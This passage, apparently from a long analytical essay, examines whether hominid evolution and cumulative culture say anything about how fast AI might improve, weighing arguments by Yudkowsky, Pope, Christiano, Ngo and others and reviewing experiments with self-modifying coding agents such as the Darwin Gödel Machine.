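The share that culture retains is a guess too. Pope's qualitative point holds even if the guess is far off, because culture would be as slow as genes only if the share were about one in 1.2 billion. But stone tools suggest that one in 10,000 is far too high for most of prehistory. Cumulative culture may have begun by 600,000 years ago, or 30,000 of Pope's generations, when the most complex toolmaking sequences started to lengthen. At 100,000 times the speed of genes, culture would since have produced as much change as three billion generations of selection, yet for most of that time people still made stone tools.

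One explanation is that most of what each generation learned only replaced knowledge lost from the generation before. In the equation for K, a group with τ = 0.9 may learn a lot in every generation without its total knowledge growing. The retained share probably rose as people copied better, lived in larger groups and invented writing. If so, Pope's factor of 100,000 was a late result of cultural feedback.

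Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (2019) reviews evidence that social learning helps animals forage and avoid predators, and that it may favour larger brains and longer childhoods. This weakens Pope's premise that a generation's learning is lost. Pope's conclusion could still hold if other animals can pass on only a fixed amount, so that each generation gets the same head start, while the amount humans pass on can keep growing.

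### What the leap implies about AI

Pope concludes that we should not expect AI to repeat the human leap. Developers train each new model from scratch, but they use most of their computing for training and little for searching for better designs. Each leading model also uses far more computing than the last, so even reusing all the earlier computing would speed up progress much less than culture did. He still thinks AI could progress very quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humans have never been able to change the architecture of their own brains, so human history contains no feedback of the kind that AI research could produce.

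In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to Pope's argument. He compares AI systems doing AI research to people working out how to train other people, and gathering training data to what parents and teachers prepare for children. He also argues that if civilization had developed through small, steady gains over millions of years, we would expect sudden leaps less than we do now, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence for them.

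Pope replied that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true. If culture would have caused the human leap anyway, the leap is not evidence about whether learning systems generally tend to make sudden leaps. This reasoning is sound, but it requires confidence that the release of wasted learning fully explains the leap, and the long period of simple tools shows that it does not. Mowshowitz's comparison is also incomplete, because two feedback loops can have the same form but very different strengths.

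*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) focuses on how people create knowledge rather than how they pass it on. People have had roughly the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in that time with nobody to teach them. Byrnes attributes this to autonomous learning, which relies on the ability to judge whether an idea makes sense. He considers evolution a poor analogy for AI development and prefers one described in *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years.

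In the equation for K, Pope's explanation is mainly about τ and Byrnes's is mainly about x, and knowledge reaches a high level only if both are high. Either way, Ev's absence describes the last 100,000 years well, because a great deal improved while the design of the brain stayed nearly the same.

### Did the improver improve?

Yudkowsky accepts that culture builds on itself but argues that people could not use the gains to improve their own brains. He therefore expects an AI that can redesign itself to grow much faster than civilization did.

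One reply is that the improver was always a person together with their tools, never a brain alone. An engineer with writing, mathematics and a computer can design things that the same person could not have designed with a stone and a stick. On this view, culture is a reinvestment loop, because people and their tools together have improved enormously and have used many of the gains to improve further.

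Both sides can be right, because they draw the boundary of the improver in different places. Yudkowsky's argument needs only the claim that one important input stayed fixed. Let K be accumulated know-how and B the ability of the brain:

dK/dt = B × K

If B stays at 1, know-how grows exponentially and reaches 148 at time 5. Suppose instead that know-how also improves the brain, but weakly, with B = K^0.1, so that a tenfold increase in know-how makes the brain only 26% better. Know-how then reaches 1,024 at time 5 and goes to infinity at time 10.

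This result depends on culture already growing exponentially with a fixed brain. If the equation were dK/dt = B × √K instead, the same weak link would speed up growth without causing a blow-up. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, but its workforce has grown too. A constant number of people with unchanged brains might have produced slower growth, in which case an AI would need a stronger link between know-how and ability for a blow-up.

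### Gains that happen only once

Even if humans gained a great deal from culture, the gain may not be repeatable. Yudkowsky considers how much of the reason that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have reached the Moon is individual intelligence, and how much is that there are many more humans, who can share what they know. The more numbers and communication explain the difference, the less we can expect from further improvements to the brain.

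In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and children aged two and a half. Both groups got about 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, which included learning from a demonstration, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. This suggests that humans have an early, special advantage in learning from others. But the children were very young, and human testers may have put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage.

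Chimpanzees raised among people show that access to human culture is not enough to learn it as people do. Washoe, the first chimpanzee to learn American Sign Language, acquired about 130 signs, far fewer than the number of words a child learns in a few years. Human brains alone may not be enough to maintain technology either. Rising seas cut Tasmania off about 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Henrich attributes the losses to a population too small to maintain difficult skills, though other researchers think the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. If Henrich is right, people with the same brains can keep or lose technology depending on how many others they can learn from.

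Culture and individual ability depend on each other, so there is no natural way to say how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to each. Yudkowsky makes the same point by arguing that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains.

He then considers whether communication was a threshold that humans have already crossed. In his example, what a civilization can do depends on its largest pool of combined thinking. Suppose a pool consists of one person's thinking plus a share of everyone else's:

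| People | Share of others' thinking that adds up | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

In a population of 100 million people, going from no sharing to 1% makes the largest pool a million times bigger, while going from 1% to 100% makes it only a hundred times bigger. A thousand perfect communicators would also have a smaller pool than 100 million poor ones. On these assumptions, humans have already made most of the proportional gain from sharing, and a small group of AI systems that communicated perfectly would not repeat it.

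Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the printing press. If speech had already provided most of the gain, it is hard to see why such large gains followed printing and the Industrial Revolution. A hundredfold gain would also be enormous by ordinary standards. He argues that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, so that is no reason to expect gains to stop now.

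A similar argument is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality and can already understand anything that can be understood, since a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation by hand. Yudkowsky replies that someone who simulated John von Neumann this way still wouldn't understand linear algebra. He doubts that a species as young as ours has passed every important threshold, and names several abilities we lack, such as rewriting our own algorithms or expanding onto new hardware. This is a good reason not to assume that we are at the limit, but we cannot learn from the hominid record how much those abilities would be worth.

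### Population growth as a test

A cultural loop can be tested in a way that brain evolution can't. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer people, and more people meant more potential inventors. Population was therefore both a result of past improvement and a source of new effort.

The economist Michael Kremer used this idea in a 1993 paper covering population from one million BC to 1990. In his basic model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, everyone can use the invention, and population grows to the size that technology can support. The growth rate is then proportional to the population, N:

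dN/dt = cN²

In this model, ability grows at a rate proportional to its own square (r = 2 in Ord's terms), so population would become infinite at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a very similar curve in 1960, which put that date at 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

If every year of human life improves technology by the same percentage, as the model assumes, each doubling of the population should take the same number of person-years, whereas if the number of people made no difference, each doubling should take the same number of calendar years. The table compares both predictions with the estimates Kremer used.

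| Period | Population at start and end, millions | Years per doubling | Person-years per doubling, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 0.125–1 | 233,000 | 98 |
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1–4 | 145,000 | 290 |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4–170 | 1,850 | 37 |
| AD 1–1500 | 170–425 | 1,130 | 290 |
| 1500–1900 | 425–1,625 | 210 | 150 |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625–5,333 | 52 | 140 |

The years each doubling took fell more than 4,000-fold, while the person-years it took varied only about eightfold, with no clear trend. A strong reinvestment loop would produce this pattern, and a process with a constant supply of effort could not easily match it.

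Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions had started with more people, so the model predicts that their technology would advance further. By 1500, the Old World had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. But geography could have had the same effect, because Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming. There are too few regions to tell the two explanations apart.

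The first two rows of the table deserve little trust because researchers produced the estimates by guessing how many people a given area could support. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that even much later figures are too unreliable to show continuous acceleration. Growth may instead have been slow for thousands of years and then sped up around the Industrial Revolution. In the table, doublings during the farming period took far fewer person-years than in any other period. A warmer, more stable climate may have made farming possible, and the model does not include climate.

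The loop also stopped working in its simple form. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%, because richer people chose to have fewer children. Between 1990 and 2026, growth was so slow that a doubling would have taken about 380 billion person-years. Technology kept advancing, but the number of inventors no longer grew with it at the old rate. Kremer expected such a change and included falling birth rates in a fuller version of his model.

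Other evidence suggests that extra people add less than the basic model assumes. In a 2010 comparison of ten island societies in Oceania, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that societies with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, which works out to about 24% more kinds for each doubling of population. Critics replied in 2016 that population size does not reliably predict tool complexity in other parts of the world.

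Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about how much adding people helps. He thinks science has advanced at a roughly constant pace despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. His example is a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that the example is weak, because Kasparov had been reading their discussion. Still, if the number of researchers matters so little, the cultural loop was weaker than Kremer's curve implies, and something else must have caused the acceleration.

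Whatever its exact strength, this feedback worked through the number of people and what they knew. Human brains hardly changed during the last 10,000 years, the period with the best data. The population record can therefore show that a loop is possible without better brains, but not how much an improvement in brains would add.

### Where the fixed optimizer ends

Cumulative culture makes some parts of the hominid record much less useful than others as evidence about a fixed optimizer. The boundaries between these parts are uncertain because tools are the main evidence of when culture began to accumulate.

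| Period | Main source of improvement | What the record can test |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 600,000 years ago | Genetic evolution, with simple traditions | Returns under a nearly fixed optimizer |
| About 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | Genes and culture together | The combined result of returns and feedback |
| The last 100,000 years | Culture, with nearly unchanged brains | Feedback through knowledge and numbers |

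If even the earliest stone tools depended on unbroken teaching, some feedback may have begun more than three million years ago. But toolmaking changed so slowly at first that any loop was probably weak.

This division weakens the comparison at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument. Finding out whether brains became harder to improve requires comparing an early stretch of evolution with a later one. In Gingerich's series of skulls, brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago and again after 700,000 years ago. The earlier phase probably came before cumulative culture, but most of the later one falls in the period when genes and culture may have been acting together. If culture had raised the value of a good brain by then, brains could have kept growing at the same pace, or faster, even if each improvement had become harder to find.

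## Whether evolution's returns carry over to engineers

Even if someone extracted a reliable returns curve for natural selection from the hominid record, it would show only how much effort a blind process needed for each gain in ability. People who build AI can plan ahead, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument to connect their effort with selection's.

### Selection's effort as a ceiling

Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each step no harder than natural selection did. Evolution, for example, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times. Wheels are very efficient, and the molecule that makes ATP, the body's fuel, contains one. But it is hard to find a series of useful intermediate forms that leads to a wheel, especially in an organ that has to grow from tissue. An engineer can picture the whole wheel and then build it. Yudkowsky therefore expects selection to get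 stuck where foresight and abstract knowledge would carry an engineer through, and rarely the reverse. He compares selection to car makers who need a thousand generations to adopt each 2% improvement in engines, and who fail to adopt it 96% of the time.

Engineers should then need no more effort than selection for each step. Selection also has a head start of several hundred million years, but Yudkowsky finds this less intimidating than it sounds because a single gene with a 3% advantage can take 875 generations to spread.

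A ceiling this high excludes very little, because selection took about 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, and any seriously proposed engineering project would be shorter than that. To predict how long engineers will need, we have to make an assumption about how far below the ceiling their time falls at each step.

The ceiling is also less secure than the example of the wheel suggests, because selection, though blind, searches on an enormous scale. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of neurons in all living animals at roughly 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. A more efficient search would need far fewer operations, but they could not say whether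 the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Engineers who can't search on evolution's scale have to rely on understanding instead, and the ceiling holds only where they understand enough to do without that search.

### Eighty years and then ninety

To test his argument, Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI that is as intelligent as *Homo erectus* but still too weak to help much with its own development. He asks whether it would be surprising if they then took another ninety years to reach the human level.

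He says he would be astonished. The table shows why, using 500 million years as a round figure for the evolution of brains up to *Homo erectus*.

| Stretch | Natural selection | Engineers | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First brains to *Homo erectus* | 500 million years | 80 years | about 6 million |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.8 million years | 90 years | 20,000 |

If engineers kept the advantage over natural selection that they had in the first stretch, they would finish the second in about fifteen weeks. The second stretch would take them ninety years only if that advantage shrank about 300-fold just as they reached *Homo erectus*.

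Yudkowsky concedes that this could happen. One curve can lie below another everywhere and still have a different shape. Perhaps everything up to *Homo erectus* was hard for selection and the rest was easy, while both are moderately easy for engineers. Both rows of the table stay within the ceiling, so we can't use the ceiling to rule out either one.

Yudkowsky replies that this is possible but improbable. No observation suggests that the two curves differ in this particular way, and such a specific irregularity deserves a low probability without evidence. Brain anatomy also counts against it. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have built the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum, the limbic system and the areas that recognise objects. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and it would be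 odd if engineers could build all of these parts but not the little that remained.

Rising selection pressure does not explain the gap between fifteen weeks and ninety years. If the pressure on brains had risen about 310-fold after *Homo erectus*, a constant advantage would predict ninety years. But a rise that large is possible only if ability had previously explained at most about one part in 100,000 of the variation in offspring. A tenfold rise is more plausible, but it would lengthen the fifteen weeks only to about three years.

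The argument about shape is weaker. Yudkowsky adds that the two curves are bound to differ somewhere, and that an outcome is much more probable if many different irregularities would produce it than if it needs a single special one. Many irregularities seem able to produce a slow final stretch. Engineers might run short of good tests for advanced reasoning, or of examples to learn from, or they might reach the earlier level by a shortcut that leads no further. These are guesses, but together they make a slow finish less surprising than the exact figures of eighty and ninety years.

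Yudkowsky himself allows for the shortcut. If he learned from the future that both stretches had taken equally long, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other tasks. AI has taken a route of this kind. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he describes the systems of that time as better than chimpanzees at many video games and at producing text, but less deeply general. Since then AI has advanced a great deal without passing through a stage that resembles *Homo erectus*. The cake-and-icing argument applies to engineers who build a hominid brain part by part, which nobody is doing.

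The timetable also depends on the AI being unable to help improve itself. Yudkowsky notes that a sped-up *Homo erectus* with a special talent for programming might improve itself to the human level, since blind selection was enough to produce the same improvement.

### Limits that engineers do not share

Engineers may also do better than selection without being better designers. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) discuss this possibility for human enhancement in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They argue that anyone who proposes an improvement to the body should be able to explain why people have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of explanation.

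- **Changed tradeoffs.** Selection balanced costs and benefits for a life of hunting and gathering. The brain accounts for 60% of a newborn's metabolism, and before modern medicine a large head or a long childhood was dangerous. Food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, so a change that once did more harm than good might now be worth making.
- **Value discordance.** Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people often want something else. A mediocre technician who could never design a car can still turn one into a crude device for collecting rainwater.
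- **Evolutionary restrictions.** People have tools and materials that selection never had, and with them may build things that selection could not reach.

The first two explanations apply even more strongly to machines than to people, because a computer does not have to fit through a birth canal or share its energy with an immune system. Shulman and Bostrom add two more obstacles that a developer who wants intelligence can ignore. Dangerous surroundings make learning less valuable, since an animal that dies young has little time to use what it has learned, and much of natural selection goes into an ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites.

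But engineers would have these advantages because their constraints and goals differ from selection's. The advantages would put the engineers' curve below selection's without making the two curves similar in shape. If energy and childbirth held back the last stages of brain growth, for example, engineers would gain most of their advantage there, and would find the human stretch even easier than Yudkowsky expects. If selection for intelligence was weakest in the earlier stages, they would gain most of their advantage there instead.

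Only the third explanation depends on which designs a search can reach, as the wheel example does. Bostrom and Sandberg treat this explanation most cautiously. They point out that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the most advanced technology. They would accept the explanation only if someone can show that a feature is practically impossible without a certain tool and easy with it. The wheel comes close to meeting this standard, but nobody has shown that the steps to human intelligence meet it.

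### A goal that selection did not have

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the difference in goals to argue against the comparison with evolution. He expects AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because within a few million years of the split from chimpanzees, a modest genetic change turned an animal with hardly any technology into one that has reached the Moon.

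Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for technological ability. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on doing science or accumulating culture, so there may be simple changes that would make it far better at both but that selection did not favour. Selection cannot favour a skill for its benefits to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge even if their group gains a lot. When circumstances change, a skill's reproductive value can rise quickly, and the skill may then improve quickly too. He writes that evolution changes steadily in whatever it is selecting for but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". He expects AI's usefulness to improve steadily because developers will aim for it throughout.

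If he is right, the suddenness of the human leap is poor evidence that AI will make a similar one. His objection also weakens the returns curve, because most of the selection that made chimpanzee-like animals good at surviving was not for technological ability. Only an unknown part of the time before the hominids should then count as time spent developing that ability.

Yudkowsky agrees with part of this in the 2021 exchange. He says that chimpanzees were not bred for generality, and that people who aim for it should expect a curve of at least a somewhat different shape. But he thinks the human case is still evidence about the space of possible designs. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added few between chimpanzees and humans. The resulting brains were good at making handaxes and outwitting other hominids, and they turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering as well.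 So a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can make a huge range of skills possible, whatever the addition was selected for.

Even if engineers work in different circumstances from evolution, Yudkowsky thinks Christiano still has to explain why they would find a series of partly general designs, each with a large share of the next one's economic effect. Yudkowsky objects that a design with 95% of the parts often has far less than 95% of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but build no spacecraft.

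This is a good argument that large jumps exist in the space of designs, but it doesn't show that AI developers will come upon them suddenly. Christiano argues that if generality is so useful, developers will give up speed or low cost to get it early, in systems that are otherwise weak. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible, and expects general AI long before anyone builds something as complicated as a chimpanzee brain. He thinks that AI could still improve very quickly once someone ran it on a hundred times as much hardware. This part of his case rests on what computers can do, and hominid evolution contributes little to it.

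### Whether engineers overlook things too

Christiano's argument assumes that developers won't neglect a simple, powerful improvement for long. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He split the argument into two claims and gave each a rough probability: 50% that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30% that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

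On the first question, he compared three explanations for why no other species has anything like human culture.

| Main explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% |
| The necessary skills are too complex for such animals to evolve | 15% |

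The second row fits Christiano's account best. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener may be deceived or may never reciprocate. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite these problems, often starting among relatives.

In the first row, the jump comes from the problem itself. For example, raising the accuracy of copying from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of learners a skill passes through before it is lost. An engineer who aimed at culture from the start would see the same jump. One reader replied that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so each skill may become teachable suddenly while the number of teachable skills grows smoothly.

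On the second question, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers now leave most of the detailed design to automatic training, and often train on whatever is easy to measure in the hope that other abilities will follow, so their systems may acquire important abilities as by-products, as hominids did. And if a neglected idea works better with more computing power, the jump in ability will be larger the later someone finds it.

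In the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader noticed that these probabilities seemed to imply more than Ngo had concluded. If Christiano needs a yes to both questions, and the answers are independent, the probability that he is right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo replied that he had changed his overall view only slightly because, several levels down in a debate, people become less sure they are still arguing about the right thing. He also thought the two answers were closely linked. Without independence, the probability that both are yes could be anything from 0 to 30%.

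Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, thought the questions missed the point. He argued that simple changes to chimpanzees must exist, or humans would not have evolved, but that what matters is what selection targets. He imagined a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns it very fast. The student's progress in algebra looks sudden, but only because the earlier years went into physics. Similarly, selection favoured reproduction, not early forms of culture. Shah would expect steady progress even from developers who searched as blindly as evolution, as long as they kept choosing the most useful systems.

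Ngo then proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select, in every generation, the monkeys that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilization. Ngo asked whether the monkeys would reach one more smoothly than our ancestors did. Shah thought they would, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

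The closest thing to an experiment is the breeding of meat chickens, whose weight grew at a nearly constant rate for almost fifty years. This supports the view that progress is steady in whatever trait a breeder selects for. But size is easy to change in small steps, and a breeder can weigh a chicken at any stage. Breeders of monkeys would have to recognise the beginnings of civilization in animals that had none. AI developers have a similar problem if the most important ability is hard to measure until it is nearly complete. So Shah's argument is convincing for abilities that developers already test, but Ngo's doubt still applies to the others.

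### Observers exist only where intelligence evolved

The effort that selection spent on Earth could greatly understate how hard it is to evolve intelligence, though we have so far treated it as a fair measure. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone wondering about the difficulty would live on a planet where it had evolved. In that case, Yudkowsky's ceiling would be the effort that a very lucky search took.

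Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more such observers. But under the same principle, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that infinitely many such observers exist must become certain that they do. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. The fact that intelligence evolved is then no evidence about how hard it is to evolve, since every observer would find the same, so the evidence has to come from other details of the evolutionary record.

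One such detail is that other lines of animals also became clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. The line that leads to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Octopuses use tools, and a crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to fetch food. Our existence did not require any of this, so it is fair evidence that selection can get from simple nervous systems to clever animals without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence that selection can get to human-level intelligence without such luck, because octopus or crow brains may work in ways that can't reach that level, and because the shared ancestor may already have had some lucky feature.

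### Why six million years is a short time

Hanson illustrates the other detail, timing, with someone who must pick five locks in sequence within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one typical success, the times are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks can still be recognised, but the three hard ones took about the same time, although their average times differ by up to a factor of 100.

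This happens because a very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Making it ten times harder makes every successful run a tenth as likely, whether the lock opens early or late in that run, so successes are rarer but the opening times within them are spread the same way. Hard steps are therefore scattered over the whole of the available time, whatever their difficulty.

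Evolution has as long as Earth can support life, perhaps 5.5 billion years, of which about four-fifths have passed. The chance that *n* hard steps all fall within the first four-fifths is 0.8ⁿ, which drops to 21% for seven steps, so there were probably only a few.

Suppose a very unlikely step first became possible when the human and chimpanzee lines split, about six million years ago. On planets where it succeeded, it would have been about equally likely to come at any time in the billion or so years that were left, so the chance that it came within the first six million is about 0.5%. For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks the hominid stretch of evolution was about as easy for selection as it looks. He is less confident in extending the argument to the fifty million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, for which the same calculation gives about 5%.

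Shulman and Bostrom draw a slightly weaker conclusion, that *at most one* hard step happened in the last six million years. The exception matters because observers may appear soon after the final hard step, however long that step took to happen. If any animal with a fairly clever brain could already have taken it, the wait may have begun hundreds of millions of years before the hominids, and it would not be suspicious that the step finally happened in our own line. In a set of slides, Shulman lists a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human among the remaining possibilities.

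*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a step could fit a gradual fossil record. A brain might have an easy part, which ordinary selection can keep improving, and a hard part, for which it at first has only a crude substitute. The real version then appears by luck and replaces the substitute, while the easy part keeps evolving. Skulls would show steady growth before and after the change, with no trace of the change itself.

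Yudkowsky doubts that a step that was hard for selection would stop engineers for long. He argues that even if selection needed an enormous number of planets to find a design, the problem may still be manageable for someone who can think. This is true of the wheel, because engineers know what they are trying to build, but nobody yet knows what the missing part would be for a hard step in the brain. Yudkowsky also thinks that people could copy the brains of real mice if they got stuck below that level. A hard step might show up as a point where many different AI systems stall, and progress could be easy once one of them got past it, but he has little confidence in advice drawn from such a complicated argument.

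## Measuring the missing feedback in AI research

Researchers can measure the effect of an improver that gets smarter as it goes by running the same software search twice, which they can't do with human evolution. In one run, a fixed program makes every change, and in the other, each improved program makes the next change. If the second run gets further, the difference is an effect of the feedback that natural selection lacked.

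### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran this comparison on coding agents. A coding agent is a language model surrounded by ordinary code, which gives the model instructions and tools for reading, running and editing programs. The surrounding code is itself a program, so an agent can edit its own. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They started from one simple agent and repeated four steps 80 times:

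1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of working agents. An agent that solves half of the test tasks has about ten times the chance of one that solves a fifth, and its chance halves once it has a working child.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
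4. The search program tests the child on programming tasks. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the fixed version, the original agent carries out the third step every time. It edits whatever code the parent has, so improvements still accumulate, but the editor, like natural selection, is a fixed optimizer that never gets better. The table gives the best scores on two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages).

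| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, against 30 and 24 for the full version, so most of the progress needed no feedback. The rest plausibly came from better editing, since 51% of the full version's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of the fixed version's. In a living thing this would be a gain in evolvability, and here greater ability produced it. The archive mattered more than the feedback, because agents that rewrote themselves hardly improved without the archive.

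The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the gap between the full and fixed versions is five tasks. The gap probably isn't due to luck in a single run, because three runs of the full version averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But picking the best agent on so few tasks did inflate the scores. On the full benchmark, that agent solved 30.7%.

A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and a fixed run about $10,000. Both lasted 80 rounds, so the comparison controls for the number of attempted changes but not for cost. The fixed version could have run for more than twice as many rounds for the price of one full run. Its gains tapered off quickly, so the extra rounds might not have closed the gap, but the full version's advantage is probably smaller per dollar than per round.

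Even the full version changed only the code around the language model. The language model, the second model that proposed improvements, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmarks all stayed fixed. Much of the reasoning behind each change happens inside those two models. When the researchers swapped in a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent's score rose to 59.5% without any further search, a gain the loop could not have produced because it could not change the model.

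The swap gave weaker results on Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 36.8% of the tasks and the starting code solved 35.6%. Many of the improvements there seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

### Whether the improver itself got better

The Darwin Gödel Machine works partly because programming and self-modification are nearly the same skill. In other fields, an agent could get better at its task without getting better at editing itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built agents with two parts, one that does the task and one that edits the whole program, including its own code. They tested the agents on predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers and on writing reward formulas for training a simulated robot.

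*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed test scores from the search. Its agents revised themselves for ten generations using only the records of earlier revisions, and took the tests afterwards. Both teams also ran a version in which the original agent made every change.

| System and test | Start | Fixed improver | Improving improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
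| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

Most of the gap in the first row, which looks like the strongest evidence for feedback, could reflect one discovery about formatting that the fixed improver usually failed to make. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and an agent that tossed a coin and formatted the result properly would score about 0.5. The robot test is more informative. The fixed improver made about half of the total gain there, close to its share in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

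SelfSearch shows much smaller differences. Each percentage is an average over two agents that attempted 120 tasks each, so the gaps amount to 4 and 7 successes out of 240. In one of the two GPT lineages, the fixed improver did slightly better. Chance could explain gaps this small.

Final scores reflect both how good the agents became and how good they became at improving agents. To separate the two, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze an editing part, gave it 50 attempts to improve agents at a task it had not been used on before (grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems), and recorded the best gain in test score.

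| Editing part | Task part | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved editing part, which had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had worked. This comparison measures feedback more directly than any other in these studies, because it holds the number of attempts constant and changes only the improver. The starting agents again scored zero because of their output format, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

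The evolved editor also seems to have given agents a head start more than a higher final score. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, agents that began with evolved editors reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a similar standard, requiring evidence that successive inherited revisions make later improvement more effective before gains count as recursive. Comparing one original editor with one evolved editor covers only a single step in such a sequence.

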